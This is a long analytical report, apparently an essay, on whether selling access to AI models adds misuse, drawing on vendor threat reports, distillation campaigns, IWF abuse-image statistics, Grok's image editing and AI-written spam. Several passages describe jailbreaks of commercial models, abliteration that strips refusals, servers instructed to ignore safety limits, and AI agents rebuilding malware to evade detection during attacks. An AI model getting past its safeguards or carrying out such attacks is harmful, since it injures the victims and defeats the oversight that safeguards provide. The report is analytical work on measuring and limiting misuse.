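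Estimates of how soon open models catch up can depend on the test, even for one ability and one model. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" and named GLM-5.3, whose weights came out less than five months after Mythos Preview. Barry's estimate, if it counts back from GLM-5.3's release, puts the model at the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, though still behind the leading models. So GLM-5.3 may be able to do some of what Mythos Preview could, but less reliably. The time defenders have to prepare starts to run out once an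 open model can do a dangerous task at all, even unreliably.

The published lags also leave out the time a developer uses a model privately before release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anyone allowed to use those models would have had more time to prepare than the table shows.

### Whether selling access shortens the lag

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models, to make a small, cheap model that performs nearly as well as a large one. They can also do it with a rival's model, using only hosted access, by sending it many tasks and training on the answers. The original model's safeguards do not carry over, so if the company then publishes the new model's weights, criminals may get some of the original's abilities without those safeguards.

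Selling hosted access could therefore add to misuse even if the safeguards stopped every criminal who used the model directly. How much it adds depends on how much distillation shortens the time open-weight models take to catch up.

Even a small speed-up from distillation would matter. With the earlier invented figures, but 1,000 attempted attacks every month, a guarded hosted model adds 3 successes a month and an equally capable open model adds 30. If the open model would arrive after nine months without distillation, the hosted model would add 27 successes in that time. If distillation brought the open model forward to five months, the nine-month total would rise to 135, with 15 from the five guarded months and 120 from the other four. Bringing it forward by just one month would double the total from 27 to 54.

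There is good evidence that distillation happens on a large scale. Anthropic attributes campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese developers. It counted over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba and over 23 million from Moonshot between May and July 2026. Shorter campaigns by DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi bring the total to about 190 million, although the companies used some of these exchanges for purposes other than distillation, such as writing code for their own research. They reached Claude through resellers and thousands of fake accounts, because Anthropic doesn't offer it in China.

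Three US agencies made similar accusations in a joint advisory on 8 September. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, they named six companies and said that since at least late 2024 these had extracted billions of tokens, or word fragments, from American models, including those of OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. CyberScoop reported that the agencies considered distillation a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI. The Chinese embassy called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*.

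These counts measure how much the companies collected, but not how much they gained from it. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also found that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning improves. Anthropic would benefit from tighter restrictions on its Chinese rivals, so independent replication would be valuable.

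People who accept that distillation happens still disagree about how much of China's progress it explains. For *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, including academic papers, patents and job advertisements, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap is narrowing, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Just Security quotes the security expert Dmitri Alperovitch calling it "part of the reason".

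The timing of the fall in the lag gives some support to the more modest view. If the agencies are right that the campaigns began by late 2024, distillation was already under way when AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in 2025. In that case, the existence of distillation can't by itself explain why the lag later fell to between four and seven months, though an increase in distillation might.

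Z.ai's description of *GLM-5.3* fits either view. Z.ai attributes all of the model's gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the later stage of training that turns a general text predictor into a useful assistant. A developer could use a rival's answers at this stage. But Z.ai also had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and such practice can improve a model without a rival's help.

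The Mythos models come closest to a natural experiment. Anthropic never offered them to the general public and saw no attempts to distil them. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks after about five months, which is within the usual range, so Moonshot evidently did not need to copy the restricted model directly. But Moonshot had sent those 23 million exchanges to Claude models that Anthropic did sell, which could have improved its own models' general reasoning and so helped them develop the cyber skills. Restricting one model while selling others nearly as capable may therefore protect the restricted ability less than it seems to.

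White House adviser Michael Kratsios predicted in April that distilled models' abilities might not hold up as American companies got better at detecting and blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If distillation mattered a great deal and companies blocked it, open models' lag should widen, but it had not clearly done so by December. That could mean that distillation explains little of open models' progress, that the blocking doesn't work well yet, or that models released in late 2026 still benefit from answers collected earlier.

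Distillation depends on access more than on payment. A free hosted model would be just as useful to a rival, and some of the accounts Anthropic found used stolen cards or login keys. Commercial scale makes the problem harder to control, because distillers can hide among many ordinary customers and buy other people's saved conversations from resellers. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to another group. Trusted access makes it harder for distillers to hide, but it also excludes most paying customers.

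Good safeguards can make distillation less worthwhile. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to extract cyber skills from Fable before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, whose safeguards Z.ai's staff considered weaker. This is better evidence for Fable's safeguards than a laboratory test, since Z.ai had skilled staff and a strong reason to persist. But Z.ai could still get cyber skills from other commercial models, so Fable's safeguards may have done little to delay GLM-5.3.

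## Recorded misuse of sold, free and stolen systems

A company that hosts an AI model can observe how criminals and spies use it, because their requests pass through its computers. In February 2024, OpenAI began publishing reports on the misuse it finds, and Anthropic and Google publish similar ones. These reports are the best record of what malicious people do with AI, although each company chooses which cases to publish. No such record exists for models that people run on their own machines, so any comparison of sold and free systems has to allow for unobserved misuse.

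### Accounts that Anthropic banned

The most systematic of these reports, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers attacks on computers. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated systems and Anthropic's investigators had caught others too, but the study included only accounts with enough detail to match the user's activity to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE.

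Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up points for how threatening the user seems, how much Claude contributed to the harm requested, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Security analysts traditionally multiply such factors, so a zero on any one makes the total zero. Adding them catches cases earlier. Someone who builds working malware scores points even with no known victim, and so does an inexperienced user who makes a dangerous program by accident. A high score therefore means a case is worrying, though it may have done little or no damage.

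Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack. About two-thirds used Claude to develop malware, and almost as many used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others inside a network the attacker has already entered. Their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Users also asked for more help with attacks already in progress. Requests for help finding user accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9% and requests for automated copying of stolen data rose by 6.2%, while requests for help building attack tools fell by 12% and requests for help with phishing fell by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk scores.

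Some of the rise is probably real, because detection of riskier users would have to improve a lot in six months to explain all of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each half-year had 300 low-risk malicious users and 150 riskier ones. If Anthropic caught 40% of both groups in the first half, it would ban 120 low-risk users and 60 riskier ones, so a third of the banned accounts would be riskier. If it still caught 40% of the low-risk group in the second half, it would have to catch all 150 riskier users to reach 56%. Its detection rate for riskier users would then be two and a half times its rate for low-risk users, up from an equal rate in the first half.

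But accounts also needed detailed records to be included in the study. Four-fifths of the users misused Claude Code, a programming tool that can write and run commands, and long automated sessions presumably leave more detail than short chats. If these sessions became longer during the year, more of the serious cases would have qualified. The score could also rise because Anthropic released better models, which contributed more to the same requests, and that would be a real increase in danger.

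The percentages describe the mix of accounts. They can't support the study's further claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing, because the sample leaves out many banned accounts and everyone Anthropic missed.

Guru and colleagues also found that a user's technical skill was only weakly correlated (0.28) with the rest of the risk score, so differences in skill would account for only about 8% of the variation. This weak correlation fits the idea that AI lets less skilled people do dangerous things, but it would also appear if Anthropic can't measure skill well. Skill is hard to judge from a conversation in which Claude writes much of the code.

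### Spies and extortionists

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company picked the most notable and novel cases, so they show what is possible but are a poor guide to typical misuse.

One group spied on Ukrainian and other European governments, diplomats and makers of military drones. Anthropic links the group to Russian state espionage, which is consistent with public reporting that connects it to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard. The group used AI to research targets, run phishing campaigns and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software began to detect one of its malicious programs, AI agents altered and rebuilt the program until it was no longer detected. Attackers previously had to do the work of developing new tools after each detection. Anthropic found that the group targeted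 more than 20 organisations. The group stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

The criminal case involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless the companies pay. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that the developers had left in them. Another broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. This affiliate then collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic thinks the criminals often did not understand the systems they had broken into, and that they left the details to the AI.

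Humans still chose the targets and decided how to profit from the stolen data. Anthropic adds that a person directed every step in several of the most serious breaches in its report, so the most automated attacks were not always the most harmful.

Both cases are good evidence that malicious people have used a commercial AI product to do serious harm, but weaker evidence of how much harm the product added. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, and a state intelligence service would spy on Ukraine with or without Claude. Anthropic tried to judge uplift by how much AI increased an attacker's speed, scale and depth, but it had no similar group working without AI to compare against.

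Propaganda cases suggest a smaller effect. A French advertising agency used Claude to write at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news sites. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response. The propaganda that did reach many real people mostly went out through state media, which already had audiences. Finding readers remained hard even though Claude made the writing easier. Anthropic banned some of these operations before they could build an audience, which partly explains their failure.

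### Why no case involved misuse of Fable or Mythos

The misuse in the September report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which Anthropic sells to the general public. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or the Mythos-class models, which it says have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to help with harmful cyber tasks. If the safeguards explain the lack of misuse, a company can sell a very capable model without adding much misuse. But there are at least three other possible explanations.

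Fable went on sale in June 2026, so people could have misused it for at most three of the nine months the report covers. Operations that Anthropic disrupted in the summer may also have begun before June, using tools built around older models.

The newer models may also have had fewer users. Mythos certainly did, because only vetted organisations could use it. For Fable, the chance of seeing no cases depends heavily on its share of users. Suppose its safeguards did nothing, there were 20 serious cases spread evenly over the nine months, and attackers chose models in the same proportions as everyone else. If Fable had 10% of users once it was on sale, there would be a 51% chance of seeing no Fable cases. If it had half, the chance would be 3%.

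Anthropic may also have missed some misuse. The jailbreak of Fable 5 shows that somebody could get past Fable's filters, and a person with that skill might also know how to avoid its monitoring. A record of detected misuse would then contain the fewest cases for the models that only the most skilled attackers could exploit.

Simple jailbreaks failed against Claude in Fasano and colleagues' tests, and Z.ai's staff gave up on extracting cyber skills from Fable, so the safeguards probably explain part of the absence. The September report can't show how large a part. A better test would compare misuse per user on Fable and Opus over the same months, and would have outsiders pose as attackers to see how many the monitoring catches.

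Even perfect safeguards on Fable would not have stopped the ShinyHunters affiliates, because they managed with the other models. Protecting only the newest model leaves attackers roughly one generation behind, much like the head start defenders get in Landolt and colleagues' game.

### New abilities or cheaper labour

Developers' accounts of what AI does for attackers appear to conflict. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) drew on more than 40 networks the company had disrupted since it began reporting. Most were adding AI to methods they already used. OpenAI found no evidence that attackers had developed new tactics or that its models had given them new offensive abilities.

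The cases in that report are fairly mundane. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so a Russian-speaking malware developer asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. Chinese-speaking hackers had it write polite phishing emails in several languages but left implausible contact details in the signatures. Members of one scam network tried to remove the long dashes that many people see as a sign of AI writing.

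Eleven months later, Anthropic wrote that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. It said that a lone activist, small groups of criminals and a state spy had each run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI asked whether attackers could do anything new, while Anthropic asked how many people they needed. Anthropic also reported that none of its cases depended on an entirely novel technique. The attackers used stolen passwords and phishing and exploited outdated software, but they did so faster and against more victims. In the earlier formula, cheaper labour raises the number of attempts, $N$, even if the success rate hardly changes. A gang that makes 3,000 attempts instead of 1,000 at the same 2% success rate has 60 victims instead of 20.

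So OpenAI's finding should not reassure us much about the total amount of harm. It is more reassuring about the worst attacks, those a criminal could not have carried out without AI, even slowly.

Better models explain some of the change in tone between the two reports, but probably not all of it. In November 2025, a month after OpenAI's report, Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which Claude Code carried out many stages of the attacks by itself. Guru and colleagues later gave the group behind the campaign the maximum risk score of 100. The group had used 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk users, but its attacks were more dangerous because its software let Claude link the techniques and choose the next step. A company that mostly sees people asking a chatbot for pieces of code will see fewer attacks of this kind than one whose users run automated programming tools. OpenAI's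 *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) still describes attackers combining AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, often using more than one AI model.

Google's reports describe a change in how attackers used AI during 2025. Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* reports that early that year attackers used AI mainly to work faster, and that the state-sponsored groups that experimented with models such as Gemini largely failed to get past the safeguards or gain new abilities. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malware that used AI to change its own behaviour during an attack.

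In May 2026 Google announced that it had found an attacker with a program that exploited a previously unknown software flaw. Google believed AI had helped to develop the program, and this was the first such case it had found. The attacker had planned to use the program widely, but Google's discovery may have prevented this. If Google is right about AI's role, AI did more than save the attacker labour. Anthropic reported a similar case involving a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates. One of the group's automated searches produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month. However, one of the students had been an intern at a security company, so this was hardly a group of beginners.

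More recent Google findings are similar. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that attackers used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of passwords in under six hours. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) presents Google's September research as a warning about weaker attackers, similar to Anthropic's claim. The November 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a continuing move from simple prompts to groups of AI agents that work together with little supervision.

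The May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* draws on Gemini's records and on the work of Mandiant, Google's business for investigating break-ins. This gives Google an advantage as a source, because Mandiant's clients may be victims of attackers who used any company's model, or none. But if nearly all attackers now use AI in some way, as Google's chief analyst assumes, finding AI in an attack no longer suggests that the attack depended on it.

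All three companies sell tools for defence, so they have reason to describe the threat as serious, and they also have reason to describe their own products as hard to misuse. Their specific cases deserve more trust than their general claims, because victims, governments and other companies can check some of the details. OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. This is a benefit of wide release, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it causes. One scammer's request may produce a message that goes to thousands of people, and the estimate can only include scams that OpenAI recognised.

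### Models that criminals got for free

Criminals can misuse AI without buying anything from its developer. WormGPT, the best-known early example, appeared on hacking forums in 2023, where its seller advertised it as an unrestricted chatbot for writing scam emails and malware. The security firm SlashNext reported that it seemed to run on GPT-J, a model that a group of volunteer researchers called EleutherAI had given away in 2021. If so, the model's developers had no product to sell, and only WormGPT's seller had a profit motive. GPT-J was weak by the standards of 2023, so WormGPT's customers may not have gained much from it.

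Some later criminal services falsely claimed to run custom models. The February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that one of them, Xanthorox, relied on jailbroken commercial models. Its operators evidently found it easier to get past a company's safeguards than to build or adapt a model.

Free models have since become much more capable, and altered copies are easy to find. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in November, in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, that the download site Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models in July with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". Abliteration finds and disables the part of a model's internal workings that makes it refuse requests. One altered version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests, according to the person who uploaded it. The original GLM-5.3, which is far stronger than GPT-J, wrote working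 attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests.

The figure of 6,500 counts uploads, and many of them may be versions of the same few models. It doesn't show how many people downloaded them or why. Security testers may want a model that doesn't refuse, and the developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that it merely makes a model answer questions. But Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, argued that a determined criminal removing the safeguards is different from a website offering the result to everybody. Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had openly marketed for cyberattacks, but the same person continued to offer another altered version.

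A company can also turn a free model into a commercial product. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes an American start-up called Abliteration that removed the refusals from GLM-5.3 and offers the result for offensive security work and for testing AI agents. The company keeps some limits, including a ban on text about child sexual abuse. Classifying this misuse risk as coming only from "free" or only from "sold" AI would be arbitrary, because the product depended on both Z.ai's decision to release GLM-5.3 for free and the start-up's decision to sell a modified version.

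People who run open models sometimes leave them available to strangers. Ollama is a free program for running models on one's own computer. Normally only that computer can reach the model, but changing one setting exposes it to the whole internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study done with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 exposed computers in 130 countries over 293 days (The Hacker News, 2026). More than a third were seen only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the observations.

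At least 201 of these computers, about one in 870, had standard instructions for the model to ignore its safety limits. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could read only the instructions that a computer disclosed. According to a news report on LexisNexis, the researchers identified potentially illicit uses including hacking, harassment, fraud and the theft of personal data.

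The study measured exposure, and perhaps few of these computers have any connection with crime. Many probably belong to hobbyists who exposed them by mistake. SentinelLABS worries that criminals could use them to produce spam or phishing emails while the owner pays for the electricity and nobody monitors the requests. That seems plausible for simple fraud. The most common models were small by current standards, with between 8 and 14 billion weights. They could write a convincing email but would probably perform poorly in the long attacks in Anthropic's cases. The exposure depends on open weights and has little to do with price, since a company that sold downloadable models would create the same problem.

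### Stolen access to sold models

Attackers can also use a commercial model at someone else's expense by stealing an API key, a kind of password that businesses use to connect their software to a hosted model. Anyone with the key can send requests in that business's name. Anthropic points out that a thief can sell the key, run attacks from the victim's account, and hide behind the victim's identity.

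A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign in 2026 entirely on stolen keys. The activist worked alone, broke into at least 14 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and built a search engine to look up members of a political movement by name. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. SecurityBrief US describes a related method from Google's investigations, in which an intruder entered a company's cloud account with a leaked access token, switched on AI services, and asked for more computing power to run them.

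Stealing a key is much less dangerous than stealing a model's weights, because the model's safeguards stay in place and the developer can still see the requests and cancel the key. But the developer no longer knows who is asking. This is a serious problem for trusted access, because a key stolen from a vetted security firm might give the thief abilities that are blocked in the public version of the model. One Russian-speaking group stole keys from an AI vendor and then tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic reports that every attempt failed, and that all the stolen keys in these cases came from customers' systems, not its own.

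Stolen access is partly a result of commercial success. The more customers a developer has, the more access keys there are to steal, and some customers will leave theirs in public code. A free hosted service that issued keys would have the same weakness, so the number of users matters more than whether they pay. Paying customers' keys are probably more valuable to thieves, though, because businesses tend to have higher usage limits.

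The trade in stolen keys is also evidence about marginal risk, because some criminals went to considerable trouble to get Claude when they could have downloaded a free model. One gang in Anthropic's report ran a fake reseller that promised cheap Claude access, secretly supplied a different model and stole the customers' logins. This suggests that open models were not a full substitute for the best commercial ones, at least until mid-2026, and so that selling the commercial ones added some risk. The evidence is limited, however, because some attackers may simply have wanted free computing. A stolen key costs the thief nothing to use, while running a large open model costs money. Anthropic's records would also not include criminals who were satisfied with open models.

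### Why hosted misuse looks more common

The published figures for each route count different things, and only a hosted service gives the developer a view of what users ask for.

| Route | What investigators counted | Who can see the requests |
|---|---|---|
| Account with a developer | 832 banned accounts | The developer |
| Stolen key | Individual cases | The developer, under the customer's name |
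| Open model on an exposed computer | 175,108 computers, at least 201 with limits removed | The computer's owner, if anyone |
| Altered open model run privately | More than 6,500 uploads | Only the user |

SentinelLABS points out that others build published models into products the original developer will never see. The lack of an 832-account study for Llama or Qwen therefore doesn't show that criminals avoid them.

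This difference in visibility could easily make hosted models appear to be misused more than open ones when the reverse is true. Suppose 300 criminals use a hosted model and 700 run open ones. The host detects 40% of the criminals using its model, which makes 120 known cases. Investigators learn about only 2% of those using open models, perhaps because the police seize a computer, which makes 14. About 90% of the known cases would then involve the hosted model, although 70% of the criminals used open ones. These numbers are invented, and it could just as well be that more criminals used hosted models, which are easier to use and were more capable throughout this period, so counts of known cases can't show which kind was misused more.

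The same problem makes it hard to tell what a ban achieves. OpenAI closed the accounts of a propaganda operation in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic exposed an operation linked to the same people, who were now using Claude. The two companies could make that connection because both hosted their models and published what they found. If the propagandists had switched to an open model on their own computers, neither company would have had a record of it, and the 2024 ban would have appeared to stop them.

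## Harm before and after public releases

Hotlines, fact-checkers, email filters and breach investigators detect some of the harm missing from AI companies' own records, because they count cases regardless of which model the offender used. If access to AI increases misuse, these counts should rise after a new kind of system becomes available.

A before-and-after comparison assumes that the period before a release shows what would have happened without it. The comparison fails if something else changed at the same time. Crime may have been growing already, investigators may have become better at recognising AI material, or a new law may have led more victims to come forward. Developers also release AI systems so often that a rise in harm seldom follows only one release.

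Changes in detection and existing trends can cause large errors in before-and-after comparisons. In an invented example, a hotline finds 100 cases in the year before a release and 300 in the year after. If it found 10% of all cases in the first year and 20% in the second, the true number rose by only half, from 1,000 to 1,500. If cases were already growing by 20% a year, there would have been 1,200 without the release, so the release added about 300. The comparison is much more reliable when investigators can tell from the case itself which system the offender used.

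### Abuse images made with AI

Open image generators appeared in 2022. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, began monitoring AI-generated abuse material in early 2023, according to its *Harm without limits* (2026), so it has no earlier count. The missing count matters less than usual, because very little realistic material of this kind can have existed before the tools did.

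The problem's growth rate since then depends on what one counts. The figures below come from the same publication, from the IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) and *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), and from The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). The 2024 total for AI images and videos is calculated from the IWF's statement that the 2025 total was 14% higher.

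| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
| AI images and videos together | about 7,040 | 8,029 | up 14% |
| Reports containing realistic AI material | 193 | 491 | up 154% |
| All confirmed reports of abuse material | 291,730 | 312,030 | up 7% |

Videos account for the whole increase in AI items. Excluding videos, the total fell by roughly a third, from about 7,030 to 4,586. Offenders may have switched to video, or analysts may have found fewer large collections. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some creators make large sets showing the same child, so a few collections can change the total substantially.

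The rise in videos from 13 to more than 3,000 is almost certainly real. IWF analysts were looking for AI material in both years, and better detection could hardly explain such a large increase. Better video generators could explain it, but the totals don't show which ones offenders used, since offenders can remove the data in a file that would identify the model.

AI material is still a small part of what the IWF finds. About one confirmed report in 635 contained it in 2025, and these reports made up only 1.5% of the increase since 2024. These figures are probably underestimates, because the IWF says its analysts can recognise some AI images only because they know the victim and know that the event never happened. But analysts would have to miss more than 30 AI reports for each one they identify for AI to explain even half of the increase. So AI has added a new kind of abuse material but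 is not the main cause of the record total. The AI videos were also more extreme, with 65% in the most serious legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

Some of the material comes from models that users have altered to depict a particular person. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 downloadable models on one dark web forum, some imitating identified abuse victims and others imitating child actors, influencers and sports stars. Users can make these models by fine-tuning an existing image model on an ordinary home computer, and the resulting files are small and work offline.

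Kapoor and colleagues had already judged that open models considerably increase the risk of fake intimate images, and the forum shows one way this happens. A child who has never been photographed being abused can now appear in abuse images. But the count of 202 covers one forum at one time, so it can't show how quickly such models are spreading or how many people use them.

### Grok's image editing

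The clearest case of misuse following a commercial release began on 29 December 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok gained a feature on the social network X that let users alter photographs of real people. According to SpaceDaily, short requests such as "remove her clothes" worked.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, then tried to measure the result by taking a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised. At that rate, Grok would have produced about 3 million sexualised images, or 190 a minute. The CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 images appeared to show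 children.

The sample is so large that the sampling error in the 3 million figure is only about 1%. The estimate for children rests on about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a wider range, from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition of a sexualised image is a bigger source of doubt. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that the CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear as well as those in sexual positions. Musk reposted pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* adds that the CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the requests, or establish whether anyone had consented. Some of the 3 million were therefore jokes, or pictures that people made of themselves. The number of victims is unknown, but it must be large unless nearly all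 the images were jokes or self-made pictures.

The CCDH's figure of 23,000 images of children in 11 days can't be compared directly with the 8,029 AI items that the IWF assessed in all of 2025. The IWF's analysts apply a legal test for abuse material, and a picture of a child in swimwear would often not meet it.

xAI's restrictions came in two steps. Newswav reports that it limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January. The first step changed who could make the images and left the ability itself on sale. It probably still reduced misuse, since most people won't pay for a prank and a payment makes a user easier to trace. After the second step, according to Engadget, the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed real people. The CCDH's sample ends at about the time of the first restriction, so it can't show how far the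 volume fell.

Governments also acted quickly. SpaceDaily reports that several countries banned Grok, and The Daily Aus reports that Indonesia and Malaysia were the first to act. They could ban Grok because it is a hosted service, but no government could have banned the 202 models on the forum in the same way.

Grok generated every image in the sample, so its role doesn't have to be inferred from the timing, which avoids most of the usual problems with before-and-after comparisons. It is still uncertain how many of the images people would have made anyway with other tools, such as existing "nudify" apps. Even if they would have made 90% of them, the feature added about 300,000 images in 11 days. The true figure is probably higher, because people didn't have to install anything or search for a disreputable website, and they could post the results where the victim and the victim's friends would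 see them.

The case supports the claim about timing as well as the claim about access. xAI added technical restrictions 16 days after launch, which suggests that it could have built them beforehand. The feature was meant for editing photographs of people, and requests to undress them were foreseeable, so it is hard to argue that only a public launch could have revealed the problem. The case is weaker evidence of why xAI launched when it did. The IWF blames companies that put users' attention and market share ahead of safe design, but showing that this was xAI's reason would take evidence from inside the company.

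Children's own reports have also risen since then. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* covers Report Remove, a service that lets under-18s in the UK report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that the child believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate roughly doubled. Grok may have contributed, but other apps may have too, and publicity about fake images may have led more children to use the service. Some of the images were edited without AI.

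### Spam and targeted fraud

Unlike abuse images, email has a long record from before the release. The email security company Barracuda studied unwanted and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025 with researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, nine months into that period.

For *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), Barracuda trained software to detect AI writing. The company assumed that people had written all the emails sent before ChatGPT's launch, so it counted how many of those the software flagged to estimate how often it mistook human writing for AI writing. The share of emails that the software attributed to AI rose steadily after the launch. By April 2025 it had reached 51% for spam and 14% for business email compromise, a type of fraud in which a criminal asks a company's employee to send money,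 often by posing as a colleague or supplier.

This is strong evidence that criminals took up AI writing after it became available, because the researchers applied the same test throughout and had a baseline. It doesn't show which model the criminals used. Some may have paid for ChatGPT, and others may have used it for free or run an open model.

AI saves spammers more work than it saves criminals attempting business email compromise. A spammer needs many messages that vary enough for filters not to recognise them. In TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, Wei Hao, the study's lead author, says attackers mainly use AI to get past spam filters and remove mistakes. Barracuda points out that business email compromise requires precision because it typically targets one senior person, such as a finance chief. The hard part is learning enough about the company to make the request believable.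 A criminal who has done that can write the email in a few minutes, so AI saves little time.

The study measured the share of emails that AI wrote, which could reach 51% without any increase in the total number of emails or victims. These findings therefore do not show that more people lost money. AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer errors than those written by people, but they were no more urgent in tone and used the same tactics.

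Tailored emails get many more clicks than generic ones, as Heiding and colleagues' small trial found. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, an experiment with 7,700 people, found that they got almost three times as many, whether people or AI had written the generic emails. So a spammer who has AI rewrite a generic message probably gains few extra clicks. The Barracuda data suggest that up to early 2025 most spammers were doing only that. The data may undercount tailored attacks, since emails that got past Barracuda's filters would not be in its records.

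### Images in fact checks

*AMMeBA* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of misinformation, covers 135,838 English-language fact checks, mostly from 2016 onwards. For each false claim, 83 trained raters recorded whether it relied on an image and how the image misled people. Most of the researchers worked at Google, and others came from fact-checking organisations.

AI images were rare until the spring of 2023, though good generators had been public for months and newspapers had been warning about such images for years. They then quickly became more common, and by November 2023, when the data end, they made up nearly as many of the altered or invented images as ordinary photo editing did.

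But such images were a minority throughout. The most common trick was to lie about what an image showed, often using a real, unaltered photograph. Someone might caption a picture of a celebration as a riot, for example. This costs nothing, needs no software and leaves no trace in the image for a detector to find.

The arrival of AI images also didn't raise the proportion of false claims that relied on images. That proportion kept falling as video became more popular. This suggests that people who spread misinformation used AI in place of other images, at least at first. But the survey counts fact checks, so it can't rule out that the total amount of misinformation grew faster than fact-checkers could handle.

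The rise in fact-checked AI images may partly reflect what fact-checkers chose to check. In March 2023, an AI image of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral, and many organisations checked it. Dufour and colleagues measured fact-checkers' interest by counting the separate fact checks each image received. The average for AI images rose sharply in early 2023, then fell to about the level for other altered images. Repeated checks of the same image can't have caused the rise in AI images, because Dufour and colleagues counted each image only once when they calculated the trend. Fact-checkers may still have been looking harder for AI images in general, and Dufour and colleagues think the rise came from both this extra attention and a real increase.

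The survey is good evidence that easy image generation did not transform misinformation in its first year. But the survey is now three years old and generators have improved enormously since, so it is a weak guide to misinformation in 2026, particularly video.

### Breaches before the newest models

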